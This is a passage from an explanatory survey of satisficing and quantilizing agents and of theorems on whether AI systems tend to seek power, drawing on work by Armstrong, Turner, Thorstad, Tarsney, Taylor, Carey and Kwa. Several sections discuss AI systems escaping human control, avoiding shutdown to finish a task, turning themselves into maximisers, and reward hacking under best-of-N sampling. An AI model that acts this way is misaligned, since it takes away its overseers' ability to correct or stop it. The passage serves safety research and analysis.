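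Yudkowsky writes in Arbital's *Other-izing* that satisficing is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 can approve of another satisficer, but it can also approve of a maximiser that it expects to reach 0.95. Armstrong goes further in *Not all non maximisers become maximisers* (2017), writing that satisficers "aren't even reflectively consistent" because they would sometimes prefer to become maximisers.

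Both views can be right because they fit different situations. In each row below, the threshold is nine paperclips and the agent can keep its rule or become a maximiser.

| Situation | Expected if it keeps its rule | Expected if it becomes a maximiser | Becoming a maximiser is |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary task | 9.5 | 12 | permitted |
| BruceyB's game show | 8.5 | 9 | required |
| Others punish maximisers | 9.5 | 7 | forbidden |
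| A task that is too hard | 7 | 8 | not satisfactory, and nor is staying |

The ordinary task supports Yudkowsky's view, since the agent approves of both kinds of successor. The game show supports Armstrong's, because there the agent cannot approve of staying as it is. In the last row, the outcome depends on what the designer told the agent to do when no option passes. If the agent must fall back on the best available option, as ALSC requires, it has to become a maximiser.

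A satisficer that plans ahead avoids the problem in the game show, so Armstrong's objection does not apply to it in a fair world. But it is still not reflectively stable, because a plan that includes building a maximiser can meet the threshold as easily as any other plan.

A satisficer could also change into something other than a maximiser. Yudkowsky notes that if policy X has an expected utility of 0.98, an agent with a threshold of 0.95 would also accept a small chance of following a policy worth 0 instead of X. It could therefore approve a successor that follows X 97 per cent of the time and otherwise accomplishes nothing, since 0.97 × 0.98 is just over 0.95.

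But a change to a maximiser may be hard to reverse. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent redesigns itself repeatedly, with a 1 per cent chance each time of choosing to become a maximiser, and that a maximiser never changes back. After 100 redesigns, the chance that the agent has become a maximiser is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, although it never had a reason to prefer becoming one. An agent that always kept its own design when that design was good enough would never drift, but a designer would have to add this as a separate rule.

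Yudkowsky also considers a "meliorizer", which keeps its current policy until it finds one with higher expected utility. It can approve of another meliorizer, but it has more reason to change than a satisficer does. In the ordinary task, the satisficer may stay at 9.5, while a meliorizer that noticed it could get 12 as a maximiser would become one.

### Whether current language models behave this way

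In February 2026, Jemal Young asked on the discussion site LessWrong how AI models might come to have goals with no natural end. The post, *What concrete mechanisms could lead to AI models having open-ended goals*, links to Armstrong's argument. Young thought training on open-ended tasks could plausibly produce such goals, but rejected the idea that a model would keep working because it was unsure whether it had finished. Young wrote that current models "are satisficers that don't seem to reason about minimizing uncertainty", and later commented that the idea of a model becoming a maximiser to reduce uncertainty "isn't empirically grounded, so far".

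This combines two separate arguments. Endless checking is the pink-car problem, which affects an agent that maximises its chance of success. Armstrong's satisficer stops once it has a 90 per cent chance of having made ten paperclips. It becomes a maximiser because that is an easy way to reach the threshold, or because its present rule would fall short of it, and neither reason involves seeking more certainty. If current models are satisficers, evidence that they don't keep checking their work doesn't count against Armstrong's argument. The relevant evidence would be how often they hand a limited task to something that has no limit.

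It is also unclear whether current models are strictly satisficers. A model can stop because training rewarded it for finishing, without comparing anything with a threshold. One person who replied to Young thought that models stop mainly because they lose track of long tasks and learn little while working on them, and that a more capable model with the same values would behave like a maximiser. Young answered a similar objection by saying that models trained to be helpful "stop just fine", but agreed that a goal such as maximising user engagement has no natural stopping point. Neither side cited measurements of what models do after reaching a goal. Young mentioned a Palisade study in which models expressed a wish to avoid shutdown so that they could complete their task, but that concerns what models do before finishing.

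## How often satisfactory plans involve gaining power

Armstrong's argument shows that a satisficer may accept a drastic plan, but not how likely it is to pick one. To study that question, Alexander Turner, an AI safety researcher, took a utility function, assigned its numbers to the outcomes in every possible order, and worked out what a satisficer would do in each case. If the outcomes have a certain symmetry, then in most of these cases the satisficer is at least as likely to choose from a larger group of outcomes as from a smaller one. An agent with more power can usually bring about more outcomes, so Turner concluded that satisficers tend to seek power.

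### Three fruits

Turner's satisficer picks uniformly at random among the options whose expected utility is at least t. The chance that it picks from a particular group is therefore

(options in the group that reach t) / (all options that reach t)

or zero if nothing reaches t.

In Turner's example, a robot chooses between a cherry, a banana and an apple. The smaller group is the cherry alone, and the larger group is the banana and the apple. If the utilities are 3, 2 and 1, they can be assigned to the fruits in six ways. Each pair in the table gives the chance of choosing the cherry, then the chance of choosing the banana or the apple.

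| Utilities of cherry, banana, apple | t = 3 | t = 2 | t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ⅓, ⅔ |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | ⅓, ⅔ |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | ⅓, ⅔ |

Counting the rows gives:

| Threshold | Cherry more likely | Banana or apple more likely | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
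| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

At every threshold, at least twice as many relabellings favour the larger group as favour the cherry. This comparison ignores ties, which make up four of the six cases when t is 2. Most relabellings therefore make the larger group at least as likely as the cherry, but when t is 2, most do not make it more likely.

The chance of choosing the cherry, averaged over the six rows, is one third at every threshold. The robot maximises when t is 3 and chooses blindly when t is 1, but the average is the same because the relabellings treat all three fruits alike.

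For a particular goal, though, the threshold matters a lot. Suppose the cherry is the safe choice and the designer has correctly given it a utility of 3. The chance that the robot takes something else is zero when t is 3, a half when t is 2 and two thirds when t is 1. The effect is larger with more options. Suppose there are 1,000 plans, the one with the highest utility is safe, and the other 999 involve gaining power. If the top half meet the threshold, the satisficer has a 499 in 500 chance of choosing a plan that gains power. A maximiser with the same utilities would always choose the safe plan.

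### Copies and retargeting

The result depends on more than the number of options. Suppose the robot can still take the cherry, but two boxes replace the other fruits. One box has a 70 per cent chance of containing a banana and a 30 per cent chance of containing an apple, and the other has the reverse. Let the utilities be 10, 9 and 0, and let t be 8.

| Cherry | Banana and apple, in either order | Expected utilities of the boxes | Choice |
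|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 and 0 | 6.3 and 2.7 | cherry |
| 9 | 10 and 0 | 7 and 3 | cherry |
| 0 | 10 and 9 | 9.7 and 9.3 | a box |

Each row covers two relabellings, so four of the six favour the cherry, even though there are two boxes and only one cherry.

Turner requires the larger group to contain copies of the smaller one. A group B contains n copies of a group A if n different swaps of outcomes each turn A into part of B and leave the other copies alone. The swaps must also leave the full menu of options unchanged. Swapping cherry with banana turns the certain cherry into a certain banana, and swapping cherry with apple turns it into a certain apple, so the original larger group contains two copies. No swap turns a certain cherry into a box with uncertain contents.

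A rule is "retargetable" from A to B if, whenever it favours A, rearranging the utilities in its goal can make it favour B. When t is 3 and the cherry, banana and apple have utilities of 3, 2 and 1, the robot takes the cherry. Swapping the cherry's utility with the banana's gives 2, 3, 1, and swapping it with the apple's gives 1, 2, 3. Either swap makes the robot take a different fruit. The only other assignment that favours the cherry is 3, 1, 2, and the same swaps turn it into 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3. These four new assignments are all different, so at least twice as many assignments favour the larger group, the banana and apple, as favour the cherry.

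Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved this in general in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Suppose each setting that makes a decision rule favour A has n permitted rearrangements that make it favour B, and the resulting settings are all different. Then among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favour B as favour A. In one of Turner's toy examples, n was 10¹⁸².

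The theorem covers far more than satisficers. With the same three fruits and utilities of 3, 2 and 1, several rules give these counts:

| Rule | Favours cherry | Favours banana or apple | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Lowest utility | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Random, with chances proportional to eᵘ | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Satisficer, t = 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Random, ignoring utility | 0 | 6 | 0 |
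| Always the cherry | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The last rule is the only exception, because changing the goal does not affect it. Turner and Tadepalli also include an agent that draws a few options at random and takes the best of them, and a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution. More generally, given enough copies, the result holds for any rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, even one that accepts only options worth exactly 1.

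Turner's result doesn't apply to a satisficer that searches in a fixed order. If the robot always considers the cherry first and takes the first fruit that meets the threshold t, it takes the cherry in two of the six cases when t is 3, in four when t is 2 and in all six when t is 1, so lowering the threshold makes the cherry more likely. The tendency Turner found therefore comes partly from the uniform random choice, and Vaniver's careful order of search would counteract it.

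### From more outcomes to more power

The fruit example involves power only if some outcomes require it. In a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left, where a ghost kills it, or right, where it can reach either a cherry or an apple. The two fruits now form a larger group of outcomes than death does. Reaching that group requires staying alive, which Turner and Tadepalli call power-seeking because a living player has more options.

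The definition of power comes from an earlier theorem about optimal agents, published by Turner and other researchers in 2021. The power of a position is roughly how well an agent starting there could do, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the three endings, death and the two fruits, have utilities of 3, 2 and 1 in some order. A dead player gets the utility of death, which averages 2 over the six possible orders. A living player can take the better fruit, which has a utility of 3 in four of the orders and 2 in the others, an average of about 2.67. Staying alive therefore gives the player more power.

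Turner thinks the same reasoning applies to an AI system that people can switch off or overrule. Such a system can bring about fewer outcomes than one that has escaped their control. If the larger set of outcomes contains many copies of the smaller, most relabellings will favour escape.

Turner and Tadepalli tried the idea on a harder game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a temple. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that chose its final screen by utility would leave the room under most relabellings. Whether a trained agent does so depends on how well it learns. DQN, an early learning algorithm, did not learn to leave the room under any of the rewards they considered, so rearranging the rewards could not change its behaviour. A later one, Go-Explore, explores far more of the game and is probably much easier to retarget. Turner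 and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be easier to retarget, and that agents trained by them will eventually tend to seek power in the real world.

The prediction reverses if the goal concerns actions instead of outcomes. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose only going down avoids death. If utilities are assigned to outcomes, most relabellings favour survival and the player goes down, but if they are assigned to actions, most favour one of the other four and the player dies. The theorem is correct in both cases, but someone has to decide which kind of goal to relabel before using it to predict behaviour.

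### Relabelled goals and real ones

People don't choose a machine's goal by assigning utilities to outcomes at random. With 20 possible outcomes, from zero paperclips to 19, there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to assign 20 different utilities. A designer might want as many paperclips as possible, or as close to nine as possible. Almost all the other assignments are arbitrary lists in which, say, three paperclips are excellent, four are terrible and 17 are fairly good. Turner accepted that the results don't account for how people would express goals in practice. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that "tends to" in these theorems describes objectives in general, not any particular agent.

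The count also doesn't measure the probability of harm. Calculating that would require knowing how likely each relabelling is, how likely the agent is to choose from the larger group under each, and how many outcomes in that group hurt anyone. A relabelling counts as favouring the larger group whether the agent has a 51 per cent or a 100 per cent chance of choosing from it. Gaining power can also be harmless, as when the agent escapes a ghost to eat an apple.

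Even the word "most" can mislead when there are more than two groups, because the comparisons can form a circle. A reader of the paper constructed a case in which two thirds of the relabellings favour the first group over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. Majority preferences can form the same kind of circle when three people vote on three candidates. The reader suspected that the main results about power avoid such circles, but the general definition allows them.

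Turner and Tadepalli state that they have not proved that people will build AI systems that seek power over the world. They say their results may not be worrying if the system shares human interests, if its decisions are not retargetable, or if they are retargetable only over actions. They also did not see how to apply the theorem to some settings with infinitely many states and incomplete information. Turner later called it a serious error to have focused so much on optimal agents in the earlier work, but still found the theorems interesting.

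Turner's best defence of the counting is that it describes possible mistakes. If a designer could have gone wrong in many more ways than right, then before we look at the details, they are more likely to have gone wrong. This argument is reasonable if design errors resemble random relabellings, but much weaker if designers usually get the utilities roughly right.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), criticises the theorems for assuming almost nothing about the people who design AI systems. At most, such a theorem shows that designers need to use some judgement. It may be hard for them to choose a safe goal, but showing this requires a separate argument. Thorstad similarly objects that Turner and Tadepalli's speculation that advanced training will produce power-seeking agents goes well beyond what they proved.

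Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the objection with a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing, blackmailing or murdering her. Thorstad values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Helping her is the best option in only six of the 24 ways to assign these numbers to the four actions. But this doesn't show that Thorstad could easily have had one of the other 18 sets of values. Adding more crimes to the list would increase the number of bad rearrangements without making Thorstad any more likely to commit a crime. Similarly, an AI system that can learn values from reasonably good training data may be very unlikely to end up with a random rearrangement of them.

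Thorstad's criticism of the earlier theorem about optimal agents works less well for Turner's satisficer. A maximiser with Thorstad's values always helps the old lady. A satisficer with the same values also always helps her if its threshold is zero. If the threshold is −120, robbery also passes and the satisficer robs her half the time, so good values protect her only if the threshold excludes the crimes.

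Another objection concerns how the theorems count outcomes. They treat being switched off as a single state that the agent can never leave, so other parts of the environment offer more options. Thorstad proposes replacing this state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do nothing except, for example, count sheep. Once Dreamland is large enough to contain copies of everything else, the same theorem implies that most relabellings favour going there. If agents would in fact go there, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would not, because a sensible agent would see little difference between Dreamland and being switched off, the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

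The same trick would work on Turner's satisficer. Suppose the cherry stands for being switched off, and the designer replaces it with ten equally harmless versions. If all the options are good enough, the chance of a harmless choice rises from one in three to ten in twelve. Listing the dangerous outcomes in more detail would lower that chance.

Thorstad also distinguishes keeping options open from taking power away from people. An agent could have a great deal of power in Turner's sense and use it to save the whales. Most people want money because it is useful for many purposes, but few would rob a bank to get it, because they care about other things too. Anyone arguing that AI would lead to catastrophe has to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity for it.

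### Newer theorems

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, agrees with the critics that the earlier theorems are limited, but finds some truth in the idea behind them. The paper considers an expected utility maximiser whose utility function comes from a random process that does not favour any outcome in advance. If one position lets the agent do everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first.

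The result is weaker when one position contains only a relabelled copy of the other. In Tarsney's example, each option gives three outcomes with these probabilities:

| Option | First outcome | Second outcome | Third outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go up | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose left | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Go down, then choose right | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

Going down gives the agent a further choice between two branches, one of which is a relabelled copy of going up. But the agent will go up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second. Both preferences are equally likely, so the extra choice does not make going down more likely. In such cases, Tarsney can prove only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less.

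Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible positions by power can predict, for every pair of positions, which one such an agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. A second position lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the rest at 1/12 each.

| Agent | Expected utility if it can rule one out | Expected utility if it can raise one |
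|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 11/12 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and nine are worth 0 | 1/9 | 1/4 |

The easy-to-please agent wants power to prevent the one bad outcome, and the hard-to-please agent wants it to bring about the one good outcome. An agent with a low cap on its utility, such as the pink-car machine, is like the easy-to-please agent.

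These difficulties matter less for an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most expected utility maximisers to find this tempting unless trying would mean giving up a lot or they can already expect to do very well without it. An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. If people are ordering a pizza together and each would happily accept anyone else's choice of toppings, each has complete power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way. Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and leaves open how often they would seek power when the attempt was risky.

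Tarsney's exception for agents that already expect to do well can apply to the pink-car machine if its ordinary plan is nearly certain to work and a failed attempt to gain power would undo that success. Turner's satisficer, however, is equally likely to choose the ordinary plan or the plan to gain absolute power if both pass the threshold.

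## Sampling from a trusted range of actions

If taking over a factory and ordering a box of paperclips both meet the threshold, a satisficer that chooses uniformly at random is as likely to do one as the other. A person sent to get paperclips would almost never take over a factory. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this difference in a 2016 paper proposing an agent called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, presents quantilizing as a formal version of satisficing.

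The design starts from a base distribution, a probability distribution over actions that the designer trusts, such as what a person would be likely to do. The threshold is a percentile of this distribution, so the agent accepts only the top fraction q, ranked by expected utility. Its selection rule is to sample the accepted actions according to the base distribution. Because the percentile is a share of probability, splitting one action into six variants doesn't move the threshold, whereas it did with the doctor's list of drugs.

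### How a quantilizer chooses

Let γ(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution. The agent goes down the ranking from the best action, adding up these probabilities until they reach q, and then samples from the actions it has passed. The probability that it chooses a is

- γ(a)/q if a lies wholly within the top fraction;
- whatever probability is left over if a lies on the boundary;
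- 0 if a lies below it.

Suppose utility is the number of paperclips, and a person would choose among five plans with the probabilities in the third column.

| Plan | Paperclips | Person | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 | q = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over a factory | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.001% | 100% |
| Order a box | 100 | 30% | 60% | 99.999% | 0 |
| Take clips from patient records | 12 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0 | 0 |
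| Bend them from wire | 9 | 50% | 39.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 19.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With q at 1, the agent copies the person. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser over everything the person might conceivably do.

### The limit on harm

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Now let c(a) be any harm that the utility function leaves out, with c(a) never negative. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer chooses a, its expected harm is

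Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ Σ [γ(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) Σ γ(a)c(a).

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times what the base distribution would cause. The designer doesn't have to know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Suppose q is 0.01 and a person would take some disastrous action one time in a million. The quantilizer takes it at most one time in 10,000. If it makes 100 such choices independently, the chance of at least one disaster is at most

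1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00995

or about 1 per cent, compared with 0.01 per cent for the person. A maximiser that ranked the disastrous action first would take it on the first occasion.

Because c is never negative, hidden benefits cannot offset hidden harms. Taylor worried about this because ordinary actions may have large consequences that nobody foresees. Suppose half of a person's actions each do 1,000 units of hidden harm and the other half each do 1,000 units of hidden good, so the effects cancel on average. A quantilizer with q at 0.5 might sample only from the harmful half. Its expected harm would double from 500 to 1,000, as the formula allows, but the net effect would fall from zero to −1,000 because no good would remain to cancel the harm.

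### Why this is the best rule of its kind

If a designer wants a guarantee that no kind of harm will rise by more than a factor of 1/q, no single action can become more than 1/q times as likely, because all the harm might lie in that action. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility possible within this limit by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as they are allowed.

The same reasoning explains why a quantilizer keeps the highest-ranked actions, even though they may look the most suspicious. If the agent sampled only between the 90th and 99th percentiles, it would draw from 9 per cent of the distribution instead of 10. Those actions would become 11.1 times as likely instead of 10 times, and the average utility would be lower. Excluding the top 1 per cent is worthwhile only if the designer has reason to think the harm is concentrated there.

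The designer still has to choose q. In Carey (2019), *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, k is the most hidden loss that the base distribution would incur on average. If there are no hidden benefits, a quantilizer's true performance is at least its average utility minus k/q. Suppose the utilities under the base distribution are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top fraction q then averages 100 − 50q, and the guarantee is

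100 − 50q − k/q

which is highest when q = √(k/50), as long as this is no more than 1.

| Hidden loss, k | Best q | Guaranteed performance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 98 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 90 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 68 |
| 50 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row, the agent does best by copying the base distribution. If a designer believes that k is 0.02 when it is really 5, the guarantee at q = 0.02 falls from 98 to −151. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes how lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, until the agent fails, possibly without warning. The right setting is also hard to learn from experience. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies a quantilising agent but leaves open how it might adjust its own threshold.

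Carey also asked what happens if the hidden part of the true reward can be positive. If it is sometimes very good and never worse than a fixed amount, either maximising or copying the base distribution has the best guarantee. If it has no limit in either direction, only copying has any guarantee. In a post from the same year, *When to use quantilization*, Carey thought this last case was the realistic one for a fully autonomous AI system, whose actions might have enormous good or bad effects. Quantilizing could suit a narrower task if doing somewhat better than a person was enough, and if everything important was either in the utility function or in the way people already did the task. The agent would also have to avoid making rare, unseen benefits rarer.

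### Building a maximiser

MIRI points out that maximising can be an effective way to satisfice without being an effective way to quantilize. For example, building a maximiser can be an easy way for a satisficer to meet its threshold. A quantilizer may rank the same plan highest, but this can raise the plan's probability by at most a factor of 1/q. If a person given the task would build a maximiser one time in ten million, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 would do so at most one time in 100,000.

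This protection comes entirely from the base distribution. If the distribution records what software engineers do, writing a program that searches for the best plan may be ordinary. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its rule when it improves itself or builds another agent. It is therefore not reflectively stable either, although it is unlikely to abandon its rule if people rarely do anything similar.

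### Finding a base distribution

One possible source of trusted actions is a generative model, such as a language model trained on human writing and asked how a good person would attempt the task. The model would have to be very reliable, because if one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a quantilizer with q at 0.01 could give harmful answers one time in ten. LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. A writer replying to comments in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought called training a quantilizer an open problem.

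The base distribution can also get worse once people know how it will be used. In a discussion under *When to use quantilization*, Carey compared quantilizing to hiring a teacher at random from those whose test results exceed a threshold. This works if only a limited amount of the measured performance is fake. If all the teachers have learned to exploit the test, there may be no such limit.

Sampling is easier than training when q is not too small. A program can draw actions from the base distribution until one falls in the top 1 per cent, which takes about 100 draws on average. A commenter on *Explained simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, suggested a simpler method that is almost as good, known as best-of-N, in which the program draws N actions and takes the best. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, so this method makes it at most N times as likely as under the base distribution.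 With N = 100, the limit is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01, but the chosen action is on average at about the 99.0th percentile, compared with the 99.5th for the quantilizer.

The same commenter noted that developers already keep language models close to a base model when training them on human feedback, by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average logarithm of the factor by which the new model has changed the probability of each thing it does. The average can be small even when the probability of one action has changed enormously. Suppose a new model gives a disaster a probability of 1 per cent, up from 10⁻²⁰, and otherwise behaves as before. Its divergence is only about 0.4, while a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6. The quantilizer has changed more on average, but it could not have raised the probability of the disaster above 10⁻¹⁸.

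### Repeated decisions

The calculation for 100 choices assumed that each action was harmful or harmless by itself. Harm that depends on combinations of actions can grow much faster. Suppose an agent names two numbers between 0 and 1 and its utility is their sum. The base distribution is uniform and q is 1/8. If the agent quantilizes each choice separately, both numbers will be above 7/8. That happens one time in 64 under the base distribution, so quantilizing separately makes it 64 times as likely.

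The agent could instead treat the pair as a single choice. It would then sample from all pairs that sum to at least 1.5, and both numbers would be above 7/8 only one time in eight. This restores the limit of 1/q, but the average sum falls from 1.875 to about 1.67.

Over 100 choices with q at 0.01, quantilizing each choice separately could make a particular sequence up to 100¹⁰⁰, or 10²⁰⁰, times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Quantilizing the whole sequence limits this factor to 100. But if the increase is spread evenly over the sequence, each action can become only about 1.05 times as likely, so the agent can hardly improve on the base distribution.

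Taylor gave an example of harm that can't be seen in any single action. A program buys or sells one share every minute, and the base distribution is a coin toss. Another computer records purchases as 0 and sales as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. If the trades happen to spell out the code of a hostile AI system, the result is catastrophic, even though no trade was more than twice as likely as under the coin toss. Someone who checks each trade can therefore miss the danger, although a program that quantilized each trade separately would not aim for this result.

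In 2018, Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilizing to sequences of decisions in a way that avoids some of this loss. In her setting, a finite Markov decision process, the world is always in one of a finite number of states, and each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. Each state s has a known reward and an unknown penalty that is never negative. A reference policy, such as the way a person would behave, takes the place of the base distribution, and the penalty averages at most 1 under it. If Z(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s and Z₀(s) is the share under the reference policy, Kosoy's agent maximises

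average reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) in any state)

where η is the weight given to the penalty. The ratio has the same role as 1/q, but it limits the time spent in a state instead of the probability of an action.

Suppose a robot can move freely between three rooms, which give rewards of 1, 2 and 10, and η is 0.1.

| Policy | Workshop (1) | Storeroom (2) | Neighbour's office (10) | Average reward | Largest ratio | Guarantee |
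|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% | 1.18 | 1 | 1.08 |
| Avoid the workshop | 0 | 90% | 10% | 2.8 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Stay in the office | 0 | 0 | 100% | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The second policy has the best guarantee of any policy. Running the robot for longer doesn't change the ratios, so the limit doesn't grow with the number of decisions. Kosoy proved that the agent can base each action on only the current state and the time, and that a computer can find the policy in polynomial time, so the problem is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation.

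The method assumes that hidden harm adds up state by state. To cover the stock trader, each state would have to include the whole record of trades, and there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible records of a million trades.

### Tasks that people almost never accomplish

A quantilizer has trouble with a task such as curing cancer, because almost nothing that a person might do would succeed. Let p be the probability of success under the base distribution and d the probability of disaster. If the successful actions rank highest, an agent that is to succeed with probability s needs a q of p/s. The limit on the probability of disaster is then

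d/q = s × d/p.

The guarantee thus depends on how rare disaster is compared with success. Suppose p is one in a billion and s is one half. If d is 10⁻¹⁵, the limit is one in two million. If d is one in a million, the formula gives 500, so it sets no limit.

Turner also points out that pressing buttons at random in *Pac-Man* achieves little, because a ghost soon kills the player. A base distribution can therefore look safe merely because most of its actions achieve nothing, and a quantilizer discards those actions. To be useful, the distribution has to be safe even among the actions that accomplish something. Such a distribution may also fall outside Turner and Tadepalli's theorem, which covers quantilizers only when the base distribution is uniform.

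Thomas Kwa's *The murderous shortcut* (2024) presents a small model of the problem. An agent has to build a tower by placing N Lego bricks in a row with a person nearby. At each step, it places a normal brick with probability ¼, places a wobbly brick with probability ¼, and otherwise almost always does nothing. With probability 10⁻²⁰, it presses a button that kills the person and places a normal brick. Kwa considers only the runs that finish the tower, as a quantilizer would if q equalled the probability of finishing.

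If both kinds of brick are acceptable, the person is probably safe until N is around 10²⁰. In another version, the person is clumsy and knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick in it. The agent can use wobbly bricks only after killing the person, and the killing doubles the number of ways to succeed at every later step. The odds that the agent kills the person are about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ × 2ᴺ.

| Bricks needed | Probability that a finished tower involved a killing |
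|---|---|
| 50 | 0.005% |
| 60 | 4% |
| 65 | 60% |
| 75 | 99.9% |

The quantilizer's limit still holds, but it is useless here. Random steps finish the 75-brick tower with a probability of about 10⁻⁴², so the limit allows harm to become about 10⁴² times as likely as it is under random steps.

A defender of quantilizers could reply that the model's base distribution is unusually bad at building towers. If the distribution came from people who finish half the time, q could be one half, and the quantilizer would be at most twice as likely as those people to kill someone. Armstrong suggested another way to make safe success common, by capping the utility at one paperclip and leaving the machine some steel and simple tools. People can be fairly confident that safe plans exist for that task, but it would be harder to be confident of this for curing cancer.

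One critic argued in 2021 that quantilizing adds nothing to the old idea of limiting how much output an AI system can produce. The argument compares a quantilizer whose q is 2⁻ⁿ with a perfect optimiser that may only use strategies of about n bits. If the base distribution favours short strategies, the best n-bit strategy has a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ, so the quantilizer will do at least as well as the optimiser. Conversely, the optimiser can find a strategy good enough for the quantilizer by using a fixed formula to generate a random-looking list of strategies. About one in 2ⁿ will be good enough, and giving its position in the list takes about n bits. The critic wrote that MIRI researchers had already considered controlling an AI system by limiting its input and output and were generally not satisfied with the idea, and therefore judged quantilizers a failure.

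The comparison is a useful measure of how hard a quantilizer searches, since each halving of q corresponds to one more bit. But it holds only up to a constant number of bits, and a constant of 100 bits would change q by a factor of about 10³⁰. For q = 0.01, the equivalence may therefore mean very little. It also compares how well the two agents achieve their goals, not how much harm they do. If the best short strategy is disastrous, the optimiser will choose it, while a quantilizer with a base distribution of human actions may almost never do so.

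### Experiments

Carey tested quantilizing on three simple computer tasks from 2019 or earlier, altered so that the score given to the agent differed from its true performance.

| Task | Score given to the agent | True performance | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car out of a valley | how far right the car is | reaching the finish quickly | 901 |
| Make a one-legged robot hop | average forward lean | time plus distance | about 3,800 |
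| Play video pinball | game score | game score, less a penalty for trapping the ball | 380 |

For each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by the given score and trained a neural network to copy the top fraction q, with q between 0.5 and 0.01. Carey compared the quantilizers with a network that copied all the demonstrations and a reinforcement learning agent that maximised the given score. Each quantilizer result came from five training runs.

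The maximisers got high scores in all three tasks but performed badly. The car stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish, the robot leaned forward until it fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers had better true performance than the maximisers in every task. Compared with the network that copied everyone, the quantilizer with q at 0.01 did substantially better in the hopping task, but those with higher values did little better. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than that network.

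The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball, because its hidden reward could never be positive. Carey pointed out that the quantilizers had only a sample from the base distribution and that the networks copied it imperfectly. The small number of demonstrations may also have mattered, since the top 1 per cent contained about 38 attempts at hopping but only four games of pinball.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies best-of-N using 12,600 responses from a small language model to each of 1,000 prompts. One reward model chose among the responses, and another, trained on human preferences, stood in for the true reward. As N rose, the true reward eventually fell. This fits the theory, because the benefit of more draws shrinks while the limit on harm rises in proportion to N. When tuned well, a softer version that doesn't always take the highest-scoring response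 reached the peak reward without the later decline.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) changes the scores instead of the sampling. A reward model may be accurate only for typical responses, so the method lowers the score of any response about which the model is uncertain. The researchers applied it to best-of-N on mathematics and reasoning problems. The method needs an estimate of where the reward model is likely to be wrong, whereas a quantilizer needs only a base distribution in which serious errors are rare.

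## Aiming for a range and limiting side effects

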